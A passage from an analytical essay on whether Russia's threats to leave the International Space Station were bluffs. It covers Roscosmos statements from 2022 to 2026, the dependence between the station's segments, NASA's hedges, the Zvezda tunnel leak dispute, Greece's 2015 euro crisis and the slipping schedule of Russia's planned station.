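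He may not have been talking about two more years of normal work. In RIA Novosti's *Баканов прокомментировал просьбу США о продлении работы МКС* (2026), published the same day, Bakanov said that the American request to keep the ISS working until 2030 implied sinking it in 2031 or 2032. So 2032 could be the year the crews stop working, or only the year the empty station comes down. In November, NASA spokesman Joshua Finch said that the agency still aimed to bring the station down in 2030 but saw no technical obstacle to running it longer (*МКС могут использовать и после 2030 года*, 2026). The partners have not announced a commitment beyond 2030.

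### A refusal to renew

Borisov gave no departure date in his announcement, and people interpreted it differently. Live Science reported in its headline that Russia would leave as soon as 2025, while Russian officials told NASA it would be 2028 at the earliest. Even leaving with everyone else at the end of 2030 would be consistent with what he said, so Russia's presence on the ISS today does not contradict it. In July 2026, Russia gave up the prospect of leaving before the others.

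The promise about a Russian station was just as open to interpretation. In one English version of Borisov's remarks, Russia would "start putting together" its station by 2024. In another, Interfax's *Russia to build own space station*, it would "have started work" on it by then. Design work alone would fulfil the second version but not the first, which requires hardware.

Russia's commitment expired in 2024 and Borisov promised to honour it, so his announcement was much closer to a refusal to renew than to a threat to withdraw. Pavel Luzin, an analyst of Russian space and military policy, read it at the time as a refusal to extend the station's life to 2030. Scott Pace, a former head of staff at the US National Space Council, said in Scientific American's *Russia Plans to Leave the International Space Station after 2024* that hearing Russia repeat its commitment through 2024 was helpful for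 planning. Of the statements in this history, only Rogozin's tweets after the invasion clearly threatened withdrawal, because they implied that Russia might leave while its commitment was still in force.

But Borisov did not firmly refuse to renew either. He warned that Russia might not renew, but worded the warning as if Russia had already decided not to. He did not reject the 2030 proposal outright, as Rogozin had done with the 2024 proposal eight years earlier, or name Russia's last year, although the partners were due to discuss the extension at a meeting three days later.

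NASA was right that Russia had not started to withdraw, but a partner that means to let its commitment run out can stay silent until the last day. In July 2022, NASA could therefore infer little about 2025 from the lack of formal notice. Lueders's conversation with Russian officials was more informative because it was about what Russia expected to do after its commitment ended.

If the talks on an extension had failed, neither Russia nor NASA would have had a replacement station ready, and both might have gone several years with nowhere to send their crews. Russia had a design for a station but had not decided to build it. NASA had agreements with three companies that hoped to launch commercial stations by the late 2020s.

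### Pressure over sanctions

Many observers thought Russia was using the station to get relief from Western sanctions. Most of the evidence came from Rogozin, who refused the 2014 extension as part of Russia's response to export restrictions, blamed sanctions again in 2021, and in June 2022 made their removal a condition for talks.

Luzin (2022), in *Half-hearted withdrawal from the International Space Station*, gives a broader version of this explanation. He had argued in 2021 that Moscow talked about leaving to bargain with the West. In his account, it wanted to keep cooperating in crewed spaceflight, on terms that would protect its status as a space power and keep its industry alive despite the sanctions.

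The outcome suggests that Rogozin's condition was a bluff. Russia committed to 2028 ten months after he set it, with no sign that Washington had met it. In November 2026 Bakanov said that Russia was still working with the Americans on the station despite all the sanctions (*Чем РОС будет лучше МКС* (2026)). But Rogozin lost his job within weeks of setting the condition, so it may have been his own idea, and the government may never have adopted it.

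The sanctions explanation works less well for Borisov. He denied any political motive and asked for nothing in return for staying, so Washington had nothing to concede. Luzin himself thought the war had ruled out cooperation beyond the ISS, which left Russia with less to bargain for than in 2021.

### Money for a Russian station

Borisov made his announcement to Putin, and NASA learned of it from the news. This suggests he may have been asking for money more than putting pressure on Washington. He told Putin that the space industry was in a "difficult" situation, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia to Exit International Space Station ‘After 2024,’ Space Chief Confirms* (2022). According to Luzin, Roscosmos had been in decline since 2021, partly because it had lost its contracts to carry American astronauts and supply rocket engines.

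Leaving the ISS early would have helped the case for a new station. It would have freed money, since Rogozin had said in February 2022 that Russia would find it hard to pay for both stations. It would also have left the government with a gap in crewed flight that only a new station could fill. Solovyov, whose company would build the station, lobbied openly for it and hoped "to convince the government" by the end of the year. Luzin thought Borisov's meeting with Putin might have been meant to put pressure on the government.

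If this was the aim, Borisov's announcement was premature. Luzin pointed out that no government decision backed it and called it a "non-binding verbal intervention". That is hard to reconcile with the Kremlin's claim that Russia had decided long ago, unless the Kremlin meant that Putin had approved the idea but the government had yet to pay for it. Solovyov's account supports that interpretation, because he said the president backed the proposal while the government still needed persuading.

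This explanation accounts less well for the later extensions, because each one made a new station less urgent and kept Russian money committed to the old one. Officials could still defend the extensions as a way to avoid a gap between stations while the new one was late. Manturov did roughly this in October 2026, when he said that an extension would leave the Russian plans unchanged.

### Doubts about the old modules

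Borisov's own explanation was that the station was wearing out. He said on 29 July 2022 that experts could not predict when its failures would become an "avalanche" and endanger the crew. He said he had named the period after 2024 because this might happen then.

His concern had a factual basis. Solovyov said that the first modules, designed for 15 years, had already served more than one and a half times as long. Crews were spending more time on repairs and less on experiments. Roscosmos was also waiting for its engineers to review the hardware's condition. They finished in February 2023, and two months later Russia committed to staying through 2028. This timing is what one would expect if Russia had delayed its answer until it knew how long its modules would last.

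The engineering explanation can also account for the choice of 2028. Scientific American reported in July 2022 that NASA had argued the station could operate safely until 2028, although its leadership wanted 2030. But Solovyov also hoped to launch the first module of the new station in 2028, so the date suited Russia's plans whatever the review found.

The station's condition cannot fully explain what Russia said and did, however. Krikalev spoke of a safety margin two months before Borisov warned of an avalanche. In June 2026 an air leak in the Russian segment got worse, and five of the seven people on board took shelter in an American spacecraft. The following month, Russia agreed to stay two years longer. An agency that set its dates purely by the state of its modules would probably have dealt with the leak first.

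### Talk for an audience at home

Scott Kelly, a retired NASA astronaut who spent nearly a year on the station, called Borisov's announcement "more vague, open-ended bluster". He expected the Russians to stay as long as they could afford to, because the programme gave Putin credibility at home and abroad.

Kelly's argument better explains why Russia would stay than why Borisov would announce that it was leaving. If the ISS brought Putin prestige, he would have lost some by giving it up. Borisov presumably wanted to promise something more impressive, a station that belonged to Russia alone. Luzin wrote that Roscosmos and the government seemed to be playing for time and staging a show about a new station to entertain the Kremlin rather than the Russian public.

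This explanation is supported by the fact that Russian officials told Putin and the public that Russia had decided to leave, and on the same day told NASA that it would stay until at least 2028. But a badly coordinated agency with a new chief might also send such mixed messages. The explanation is hard to test because almost any public statement by a Russian official could be meant for the Kremlin.

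The four explanations can all be true, but they fit some speakers better than others. Sanctions explain most of what Rogozin said. Borisov's announcement makes more sense if Roscosmos wanted a new station, did not know how long the old one would last and had not yet decided when to leave. That would explain why he named no date, asked for nothing and promised to wait for a replacement, and it fits what Russia did next. The officials who spoke to NASA on 26 July 2022 named the same year that Russia committed to nine months later, so they were a better guide than either head of Roscosmos.

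### What Russia gained

The threats do not appear to have brought Russia any relief from sanctions, the only concession it openly demanded for staying on the ISS. The agreement to exchange crew seats was useful to Russia, but the two sides had been negotiating it for years and signed it before Borisov's announcement. It involved no payment and helped both countries equally, since each needs its own people on board to run its half of the station.

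The agreement of July 2026 contains little that looks like a reward either. *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* lists the extension, more seat exchanges and closer coordination to keep satellites from colliding. NASA asked for the coordination, and according to Anadolu's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı*, Bakanov said the seat exchanges also continued at the Americans' request. This let him present Russia as a partner that others still needed. Isaacman's visit to Baikonur, the first by a NASA administrator for a launch since 2018, gave the same impression, and he and Bakanov also talked about cooperating after the ISS. Russia obtained these gains in status by agreeing to stay.

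Russia did gain flexibility. From 2023 to 2026 it could have left in 2028 without breaking a promise, while the other partners had committed to 2030. This was useful because Russia did not know when its own station would be ready. It is harder to say whether the talk of leaving also brought in money for that station. Energia had signed its contract for the concept design in the spring of 2022, before Borisov took over.

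Because Russia had committed to the ISS only to 2028, NASA could no longer count on Russian cargo craft to bring the station down in 2030. Borisov had said that the partners could probably not do this without Russia. NASA asked Congress for money to develop its own vehicle, which could cost up to $1 billion.

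## Leverage that comes from the damage a departure would do to others

The others may make concessions to a partner that threatens to leave, even when they are sure that it wants to stay. They may do so because a quarrel can get out of hand and end a project that everybody wanted to keep, and because a partner that stays can still delay its work or put off a repair. The fourth premise of the bluff argument, that a threat known to be empty wins nothing, rests on the assumption that a joint project breaks up only when a partner decides to leave.

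### Credibility and stakes

The more a partner's departure would harm the others, the more they would give up to prevent it. That harm does not make the threat to leave more credible, because credibility depends on how much leaving would harm the partner making the threat.

When Rogozin asked who would stop the ISS from falling on the United States or Europe, he was pointing to the harm a Russian departure could do. He had a point about geography, because the station never passes north of 51.6 degrees latitude and most of Russia lies beyond that. But he gave no reason to think Russia would cause such a crash, which would destroy its own half of the station and the only place its cosmonauts could fly to.

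On the ISS, the same connections would make a Russian exit ruinous for both NASA and Russia. Closer interdependence therefore raises the stakes of a departure but makes a threat to leave less credible. Iceland's exit from the whaling convention was the opposite case, since the threat was easy to believe and the departure did little harm to the remaining members.

This leverage also depends on how much the others still want the project. In July 2022 NASA's manager for the ISS said the agency was going to 2030 "full up". Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who tracks spacecraft, was less sure the station was worth saving. He told Aubourg and Ahmed (2022), in *When Russia leaves, what's next for the International Space Station?*, that the United States could use a Russian exit as an excuse to spend its money on a planned station near the Moon. If NASA had agreed with him, Russia would have had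 much less leverage.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that a country can threaten a disaster that would ruin it as well by making a threat that leaves something to chance. The country creates a real danger that the disaster will happen and maintains it until the other side gives way, so it does not have to convince anyone that it would choose the disaster. Schelling compared this to two climbers roped together on a slope that gets steeper towards the edge. Neither would believe that the other was going to jump, but either could frighten the other by moving to where he might slip.

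Suppose that the threatening partner would lose 100 from a break-up and the others would lose 200. The partner wants a concession that is worth 10 to it and would take 10 from the others. Nobody would believe a threat to leave, because the partner would lose 100 over a concession worth 10. But suppose the partner instead starts a dispute that has a 1% chance each month of wrecking the project and ends only when the others give way. The expected loss each month is 1 for the partner and 2 for the others. If the others expect the dispute to last more than five months, they would lose less by giving way at once. Starting the dispute is worthwhile for the partner as long as it expects them to give way within ten months.

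The danger has to be partly outside the partner's control, or the others could wait for the partner to remove it at the last moment. It must also end when they give way, since otherwise they would gain nothing by doing so. Sometimes the damage will happen anyway, so a partner that often uses this method will probably eventually lose a project it never meant to leave.

Rogozin's tweets do not seem to have created a danger of this kind. NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, dismissed them at the time: "That's just Dmitry Rogozin. He spouts off every now and then." He added that Rogozin had always worked with NASA in the end and that the other Russians in the programme were professionals. Nelson could dismiss the tweets because the daily work on the station had not changed.

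Russia could have created such a danger. Drag from the thin air at the station's altitude lowers its orbit slowly, and cargo craft raise it only every few months, so the others would have time to react if a partner stopped these boosts. Refusing to move the station out of the way of debris could lead to disaster much sooner, but it would endanger Russian crew members as much as everyone else. There is no sign that Russia stopped the boosts or refused to move the station.

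Politics was more likely to cause a breakdown. Sanctions and insults could have led Washington or Moscow to forbid work on the ISS that both space agencies wanted to continue. This was plausible, because Europe ended its close cooperation with Russia on science missions and launch vehicles after the invasion of Ukraine. Rogozin's behaviour may have made a similar break on the ISS a little more likely, whether or not he intended it.

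### What each half of the station supplies

In early 2022, while Rogozin was making his threats, NASA published answers to common questions about the ISS. Universe Today's *Wondering how Dependant ISS is on Russia?* described them as an indirect reply to him and to the video in which the Russian modules detach and fly away. NASA wrote that the station "was not designed to be disassembled". The two halves have many connections inside and out and depend on each other's software. If separated, each would also need a way to hold its own altitude and orientation.

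The later edition of these answers, NASA's *The International Space Station*, updated in July 2024, sets out who supplies what.

| Function | Main supplier | What the other side contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the orbit and avoiding debris | Russia, with its own segment's engines and Progress cargo craft | Limited boosts by American cargo craft |
| Attitude control, or keeping the station pointed the right way | The United States, with gyroscopes | Russian thrusters take over during dockings and when the gyroscopes reach their limits |
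| Electrical power | The United States, whose solar arrays also feed the Russian segment | Russia meets only part of its own needs |
| Communications with the ground | The United States, with relay satellites | Russian ground stations and satellites give less continuous coverage |
| Oxygen and removal of carbon dioxide | Both | Each half has its own system |

The partners in the International Space Station also depend on each other's people. Houston controls one half of the station and Moscow the other. The agencies do not train their crews to run each other's segments unaided, so if equipment failed in the Russian half after the cosmonauts had left, the remaining astronauts would not be fully prepared to deal with it.

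The original plans would have made the partners somewhat less dependent on each other. The 1998 *Memorandum of Understanding* between NASA and the Russian Space Agency provided for a Russian power platform that would generate 19 kilowatts on average, compared with 75 from the American arrays. Russia never launched it. The memorandum also listed European cargo vehicles that could raise the station's orbit. Europe flew five, the last in 2014. The United States could also raise the orbit with its shuttles until it retired them in 2011. So Russia's near-monopoly on propulsion was only a few years old when Rogozin exploited it in 2022.

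### What Article 28 leaves out

Article 28 does not delay an exit if the partners fail to agree on terms within the year's notice. On the day of the withdrawal, the memorandum that sets out what NASA and the departing partner's space agency each have to do also ends.

The drafters guarded against the loss of an essential component in Canada's case. Canada supplies the robotic arm that NASA needs for assembly and outside repairs. Because this contribution is "an essential part" of the station, if Canada left it would have to make sure that the United States could keep using the arm, and the United States would have to pay adequate compensation. Threatening to leave would therefore give Canada little leverage over the others.

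Article 28 puts no such duty on Russia, although the 1998 memorandum describes the Russian and American elements together as the station's foundation. Scott Pace, the former US space official, told Aubourg and Ahmed that it would help if Russia left its segment in place, but he did not know whether the other partners would then have to rent it. Even if Russia left the segment behind, it would be of limited use without the control systems in Moscow and people trained to run it.

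The one year's notice required by Article 28 is also very little time to replace what Russia provides. NASA has written that changing how the station gets its propulsion would take considerable hardware and software development, and significant time and money. Its new craft for bringing the station down will take about five years from contract to launch. If Article 28 had required five years' notice, a Russian threat to leave would have worried NASA much less.

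Under the article, a partner that withdraws keeps its obligations on liability and on the exchange of data and goods. Russia could therefore not escape responsibility for damage on the ground by leaving before the station fell.

### How hedging wears a threat out

In the numerical example, the others would lose 200 in a break-up, so they lose 2 for each month of the dispute. If they hedge so that a break-up would lose them only 50, they lose 0.5 a month and can hold out for 20 months, twice as long as the partner can. A threat to leave gives the others a reason to hedge, and hedging weakens the next threat.

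This happened with crew transport. In 2014, when only Soyuz could carry astronauts to the station, Rogozin suggested that the Americans get there by trampoline. In March 2022, he announced that Russia would stop selling them rocket engines and said they could fly on their broomsticks. By then, SpaceX had been carrying astronauts for almost two years. NASA had begun paying companies to develop crew craft in 2010 because it was about to retire the shuttle, not because of Rogozin.

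NASA's work on raising the station's orbit without Russia also began before the invasion. A Cygnus, a cargo craft made by Northrop Grumman, carried out a brief trial in 2018. Another made a longer boost in June 2022, shortly before Borisov's announcement. It had launched on 19 February, five days before the invasion, with the boost already in its flight plan. But Cygnus can replace only part of what Russia does. As McDowell explained, it can push the station but relies on the Russian segment to keep the station pointed in the right direction during the push. It also does not carry enough propellant to do the job for long.

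SpaceX's Dragon cargo craft can do more. It first raised the station's orbit on 8 November 2024. *SpaceX Dragon cargo capsule boosts ISS higher above Earth in key test* links this and other demonstrations to a possible Russian exit in 2028. In August 2025 a Dragon arrived with extra engines and a separate supply of propellant. Its first burn, on 3 September, lasted five minutes and raised the lowest point of the orbit by about a mile (NASA, 2025). NASA later reported that it had made five boosts by the end of December, the last more than 19 minutes long. It returned to Earth in February 2026.

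These boosts showed that an American craft could do the routine work of keeping the station in orbit for several months, but not that it could replace the Russian thrusters during dockings or when the gyroscopes reach their limits. NASA would also need a continuous supply of such craft, since each one eventually has to leave.

The most expensive hedge is the US Deorbit Vehicle, a modified Dragon that will push the station into a remote part of the ocean when the station is retired. NASA awarded SpaceX the contract in June 2024, for up to $843 million, not including the launch. NASA was already considering American craft for this job in early 2022, before Borisov spoke, and it has said that a purpose-built vehicle would be more robust than several Russian Progress craft. Russia's refusal to commit beyond 2028 strengthened the case for the vehicle but was not the only reason to build it.

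NASA still needs Russia even with the deorbit vehicle. In September 2024, three months after NASA awarded the contract for the vehicle, NASA's Office of Inspector General (*NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030*, 2024) still found it unclear whether NASA could bring the station down safely if Russia did not commit to the plan. GAO (2026), the US Congress's auditor, reported that as of June 2026 NASA planned to let the station begin to sink in early to mid-2028, partly through manoeuvres by the Russian segment. The deorbit vehicle would launch in mid-2029 and make the final burn at the end of 2030 or early in 2031.

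Russia's old commitment would have run out in the year this descent was due to begin, and NASA officials told GAO that they were still working out with Roscosmos how much support it would give. The extension that Russia agreed to the following month was therefore valuable to NASA for more than two extra years of research, so Russia still had considerable leverage when it agreed to stay for little in return.

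The United States has also replaced some of its dependence on Russia with dependence on SpaceX. NASA's Office of Inspector General warned that if SpaceX's rocket could not fly, the United States would have no way of its own to send people or cargo to the station and would have to rely on its partners again. Depending on SpaceX is probably still better than depending on Russia, because SpaceX has a contract and wants more business from NASA. But a single accident that grounded the rocket could give Russia back much of the leverage it has lost.

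Another extension would have a similar effect. NASA plans to decide in 2027 whether to launch the deorbit vehicle in 2029 or keep the station operating. NASA's Office of Inspector General noted that operating beyond 2030 would require assurances from the partners, particularly Russia. A government-owned module with its own propulsion, which NASA proposed in March 2026, could be a further hedge. It could attach to the ISS and later become the core of a new station.

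### The dispute over air leaks

A partner that stays in a project can also create problems for the others through the way it does its share of the work. The long disagreement over air leaks on the ISS shows how this can happen, though there is little reason to think Russia used it as a tactic.

The leaks are in PrK, a small tunnel between the Russian module Zvezda and a docking port for Progress cargo craft. Cracks have let air out there since 2019, and the crew has kept the tunnel sealed when it is not in use. In April 2024 the leak reached its highest rate up to then, and NASA's Office of Inspector General listed it as a top safety risk. Roscosmos was confident that it could close the hatch permanently before the leak became "untenable", but Roscosmos and NASA had not agreed on what rate that would be. *Top 'safety risk' for the ISS is a leak* explained that permanently closing the hatch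 would mean losing the port, which could disrupt cargo deliveries, and that the station would need more propellant to hold its altitude and orientation.

The engineers also disagreed about what caused the cracks. In November 2024 *The ISS has been leaking for 5 years* reported that the Russians thought metal fatigue from small, repeated vibrations was the most likely cause. NASA suspected a combination of causes, including air pressure, mechanical stress and the properties of the material. The disagreement affected how dangerous each side thought the cracks were. NASA worried about a "catastrophic failure", as SpaceNews reported, while the Russians thought it was safe to carry on.

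In August 2025 NASA and Roscosmos signed a protocol on lowering the pressure in the tunnel when nobody was using it. NASA was still unhappy about how long Roscosmos kept it at full pressure, according to ISS Tracker's *ISS module cracking still unresolved despite stopping air leaks*. The leak appeared to stop around the start of 2026 but returned in May.

In the first week of June the leak doubled to two pounds of air a day. On Friday 5 June Roscosmos decided to cut away a bracket so that its cosmonauts could reach a possible source of the leak. NASA thought the cutting could put more stress on the structure, so it ordered five of the crew to shelter in Dragon. Russia Herald's *NASA crew takes cover while Russian cosmonauts fix ISS leak* reported Roscosmos's view that the leak endangered neither the crew nor the station's systems. Later that morning, Roscosmos called off the cutting and took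 more measurements. It eventually applied more sealant.

An honest disagreement about risk explains the dispute over the leak well. If Roscosmos had been using the leak to put pressure on NASA, it would probably have delayed repairs and asked for something in return. In June it wanted a more extensive repair than NASA thought safe, which its own cosmonauts would have carried out, and it attached no public demand. The two sides had also given technical reasons for their positions for years, both when Russia was threatening to leave and when it was promising to stay.

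NASA raised the leaks again at the July meeting between Isaacman and Bakanov. Neither side has described a deal in which NASA accepted a slower repair in exchange for the extension, and what followed in the autumn suggests there was none.

In October the launch analyst Georgy Trishkin, citing his own sources, said that NASA had pressed Roscosmos into an unpopular decision to mothball the tunnel. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, Progress craft would still use the port to raise the station's orbit, but the crew would no longer open the hatch to unload them. The change gives Roscosmos extra work. Zak reported in *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda* that the cargo craft due to launch on 24 November would have to dock twice. Wicho (2026) recorded in *La cápsula de carga Progress MS-36 se convierte en la primera* that on 26 November the craft was docked at another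 Russian module, Rassvet.

In this dispute, NASA could shelter its crew and close the hatch between the two halves of the station, but it could not take over the repair of a Russian module. For years it lived with a risk it considered too high because the Russian side disagreed. A partner acting in bad faith could use the same technical arguments to stall while keeping its inside option, the use of the project. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell this from an honest disagreement.

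### Greece and the euro in 2015

Greece's dispute with its creditors in 2015 came much closer to Schelling's kind of threat. Greece was one of the 19 euro countries, and it had relied on emergency loans from the others and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) since 2010. On 25 January 2015 Greek voters elected a government led by Alexis Tsipras, who had promised to end the spending cuts that the lenders required and to get some of the debt written off.

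Tsipras did not threaten to leave the euro. Most Greeks wanted to keep it, the country had no other currency ready, and the EU treaties contain no procedure for leaving the euro while staying in the EU. His leverage came from what might happen without a deal. Greece would default, its banks would run out of cash, and the government might have to issue its own money to pay pensions. Greece could then leave the euro without anyone deciding that it should, and investors might wonder whether Italy or Spain would be next.

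This danger had frightened the creditors in 2012, but they had since become less vulnerable. In March 2012 Greece's private lenders accepted a cut of more than half in the face value of their bonds, and governments and public institutions came to hold most of the remaining debt. That September the European Central Bank (ECB) announced that it could buy unlimited amounts of the bonds of struggling euro countries if certain conditions were met. A permanent rescue fund able to lend €500 billion opened a month later. These changes protected the creditor governments only partly, because they would now bear much of the loss from a Greek default themselves, and nobody knew how investors would react once a country had shown that leaving the euro was possible.

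The creditors could also increase the danger to Greece. On 4 February the ECB stopped accepting Greek government bonds as collateral for its ordinary loans, which left Greek banks dependent on emergency credit that the ECB could limit. On 20 February the two sides extended the existing loan programme to the end of June. The talks then dragged on while Greeks took their savings out of the banks.

On 27 June Tsipras called a referendum on the creditors' terms. The next day the ECB refused to raise the limit on emergency credit, and on 29 June the government closed the banks and capped cash machine withdrawals at €60 a day. On 30 June the loan programme expired and Greece missed a payment of about €1.5 billion to the IMF. Italian and Spanish borrowing costs rose, but far less than in 2012. On 5 July 61% of voters rejected the terms. Eight days later Tsipras accepted a new programme with conditions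 at least as strict, including pension cuts, higher sales taxes and a fund to sell €50 billion of state assets. In return Greece could borrow up to €86 billion and kept the euro.

Both sides had made plans for an exit. European and IMF officials drew up a secret plan in 2012, which the *Financial Times* later revealed as Plan Z. On 7 July 2015 Jean-Claude Juncker, the president of the European Commission, said the Commission had a detailed scenario for a Greek exit. A small team under the Greek finance minister, Yanis Varoufakis, had worked on a system that would let the state and its citizens pay each other through their tax accounts if the banks closed. The system was not ready to use and would not have been a full currency.

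Varoufakis believes a firmer threat would have worked. At the end of June he proposed that Greece respond to the closure of its banks by issuing its own IOUs, taking control of its central bank and writing down the Greek bonds that the ECB held. He told the *New Statesman* that four of the inner circle's six members voted against him. In his memoir, *Adults in the Room* (2017), he argues that a write-down would have exposed the ECB's bond purchases to legal challenge in Germany, and that the ECB would have made concessions to avoid this. He resigned the day after the referendum.

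The main reason to doubt him is that the German finance ministry, under Wolfgang Schäuble, proposed on 10 July that Greece could leave the euro for at least five years. A creditor who would accept an exit has no reason to concede just because the threat of one becomes more convincing. Tsipras seems to have taken the possibility of an exit seriously. He said after the summit that he did not believe in the agreement but had signed it to avoid a disaster for the country.

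But Schäuble did not decide alone. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, and François Hollande, the French president, spent the night of the summit looking for a deal instead of letting Greece leave, so they must have thought that an exit would still do damage. The danger was probably large enough to get Greece another loan but not better terms. Varoufakis's plan would have increased the danger for both sides. With its banks already closed and no working substitute for the euro, Greece would most likely have suffered first. His claim that the ECB would have given way before that happened remains a guess.

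## How to tell a planned alternative from an announced one

When Greece's banks closed in 2015, Varoufakis's team was still working on its payment system. Partners that threaten to leave often have a replacement like this, past the idea stage but not yet working. The first premise of the bluff argument, that the partner would be worse off outside, depends partly on how complete the replacement is. The third premise, that the others know this, depends on whether they can find out how complete it is. The partner's own account helps little, because the partner has reason to exaggerate.

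### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), by the political scientist James Fearon, describes two ways a government can make others believe what it says. It can sink costs by spending money it will not recover whatever happens next, as when it moves troops to a border. Or it can tie its hands by making a public commitment that will hurt it later if it fails to follow through. For example, a president who promises on television to defend an ally loses nothing at the time, but may lose votes if he breaks the promise. Fearon called this later loss an audience cost.

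The earlier example of a reluctant European government shows why sunk costs are informative. The government valued the concession it wanted at 20. If it meant to stay, it would never spend more than 20 on a replacement, even if certain that the others would give way. If it meant to leave, it would have to buy the replacement anyway. Spending is therefore good evidence only when it is large compared with what the partner could win by bluffing. A design study costing a few million dollars is weak evidence if the prize is relief from sanctions on a whole industry.

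The partner must also be buying something it would not want if it stayed. If it builds a module that could work on either the old station or a new one, the others learn little about which it will choose.

In Fearon's model, sunk costs are simply lost. Money spent on a real replacement also makes leaving less painful, so a threat that began as a bluff can become credible as the replacement is built.

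Tied hands can have the same effect more quickly. In the example, a weak member backs down because it would get 20 by retreating publicly and only 10 outside. If voters would punish a retreat so severely that it was worth only 5, even the weak member would leave. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, because they lose nothing if the other side gives way. But they also run a greater risk of ending up in the conflict, because retreating is harder.

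### What leaders pay for backing down

A public threat ties a leader's hands convincingly only if audiences punish leaders who back down. Michael Tomz (2007) tested this by asking Americans to judge a president in an invented crisis. They disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then did nothing than of one who stayed out from the start.

Studies of real crises have found much less. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), argued that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to trap themselves. They also found that the public cares more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches what the leader said before. The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs decided any of them. In another survey experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012)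 found that a president could avoid much of the disapproval by explaining that new information had changed his mind.

All of this research concerns military threats, and leaving a space station or a research programme usually attracts less attention. Backing down probably hurts a leader even less in a country like Russia. Jessica Weeks (2008) argued that autocrats can face audience costs when powerful colleagues can remove them, but that this check is missing where one man controls everyone's career. Borisov told Putin that the decision to leave had been made, and he kept his job for almost two years after Russia reversed it.

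### Six tests

Since public statements tie hands so loosely, outsiders do better to look at what a partner has done about its replacement.

| Test | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formal notice | Written notice that starts the legal clock | A speech, or a decision that nobody has sent to the other partners |
| Money | Payments to the people building the replacement | A budget for future years |
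| Hardware | Finished parts that only the replacement needs | Drawings, models, or parts that would also suit the joint project |
| Staff | People who can do the whole job without the other partners | People trained only for their own share of it |
| Site | A working launch pad, laboratory or computing centre that the partner controls | A site that it has yet to build or that others could close |
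| Dates | A replacement that will work before the partner leaves | A replacement due after the exit |

The last test is the easiest to apply because it requires only the partner's published dates. A formal notice of withdrawal should count for less if the partner can cancel it, as the United States did at the Universal Postal Union.

These tests show whether a partner could replace the project, but not whether it will leave. A partner that fails them all may be willing to go without the project, and one that passes them all may still prefer to stay.

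### The dates of the Russian station

Russia has talked about a successor to the ISS for almost as long as the ISS has existed. Zak's *Russian Orbital Station, ROS* traces the first public statement to April 2001, when the Russian agency was quarrelling with NASA about flying tourists to the station. In 2009 Russian engineers proposed a successor made from the Russian ISS modules. According to Universe Today's *Russia's Plans for a Space Station Includes "Recycling" its ISS Modules*, Russia dropped that plan in 2017, after a study favoured staying with the ISS. In 2021 Roscosmos decided to build a station from scratch in a near-polar orbit, from which crews could see far more of Russia.

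| When officials spoke | First launch due | Plan at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 2025 | A new station |
| July 2022 | 2028 | A new station, if the government approved it by the end of the year |
| April 2024 | 2027 | A new station in an orbit tilted 97 degrees to the equator |
| 5 December 2025 | End of 2027 | A new station in the ISS's orbit, tilted 51.6 degrees |
| February 2026 | 2028 | A station that begins as part of the ISS |
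| October 2026 | 2028 | The same, but starting with a small docking module |

In April 2021 the first launch was about four years away. Five and a half years later it was still about two years away.

The delay is longer than the table shows, because Russia has changed which module will launch first. It originally chose the Science and Power Module, a laboratory of more than 20 tonnes with large solar arrays, but now plans to launch that in 2029, four years after the original date. The first launch will instead be a node module, which has ports for other modules to dock to. It is much easier to build because it is nearly identical to Prichal, the docking module Russia added to the ISS in 2021. The core module has also been delayed. As of 2024, its launch was planned for October 2029, according to Zak, and Interfax now gives 2032.

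Some of the preparation was real. Roscosmos approved the preliminary design on 2 April 2024, and industry leaders signed a general schedule on 2 July. The budget was 608.9 billion roubles, or about $7.4 billion according to TASS's *Deployment of Russian orbital station planned to begin in 2028*. Vedomosti's *Что известно о проекте Российской орбитальной станции* (2026) reported that the project was to receive about 150 billion roubles of this in the first three years. These sums are weak evidence under the money test because they are only planned. Payload's *Russia Approves New Space Station Designs* called a similar estimate "ultra-low" compared with the more than $100 billion it cost to build the ISS, and doubted that Russia could follow through while paying for a war.

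### From a polar orbit to the ISS's own

On 5 December 2025 Denis Manturov, the first deputy prime minister, said the station would fly in the same orbit as the ISS after all. Business Magazine's *Russia and India to Form Orbital Space Alliance* (2025) reported his reasons: crews would receive less radiation than in a polar orbit, and Russia could work with India, which planned a station in the same orbit.

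Outside experts thought money mattered more. Dmitry Payson, who used to work in the Russian space sector, called India "a conveniently timed additional justification" in Scientific American's *Russia Quietly Changed Its Space Station Plans. Here's What That Means*. The polar station depended on a version of the Angara rocket that had never flown, and on a launch site that had no pad for it when Russia made the plan. The station's first module had no toilet, no main computer, and no gyroscopes to keep it pointed the right way. It had only one docking port, so no cargo craft could dock while a crew was aboard. Pavel Luzin, the analyst who had doubted Borisov's announcement in 2022, thought engineers could not turn the module into the core of a station.

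The ISS's orbit removed many of these problems. Russia could reach it from Baikonur with its existing Soyuz and Proton rockets, and the Nauka module, a Russian laboratory with room for a crew, was already in that orbit.

Oleg Orlov, who runs the Russian institute for space medicine, said on 18 December 2025 that a Roscosmos council had approved building the new station as part of the Russian segment of the ISS and separating it later. According to Universe Today, all six Russian modules would go with it, including Zarya and Zvezda, which were already more than 25 years old. Maria Sokolova, a Russian journalist, pointed out that in 2022 Orlov had argued against reusing the modules, saying that 65% of samples from recent expeditions contained more microbes than the rules allowed.

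Russia has since settled on a plan that keeps only Nauka, which weakens Sokolova's objection. Under this plan, which Manturov presented on 28 October 2026, Russia will launch the node module in 2028, the Science and Power Module in 2029 and an airlock in 2030. The node will replace Prichal, which Russia will send down to burn up. The new modules and Nauka are then due to separate from the ISS in 2030. The core module follows in 2032, and Russia expects to complete the station in 2034.

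### A replacement made from the joint project

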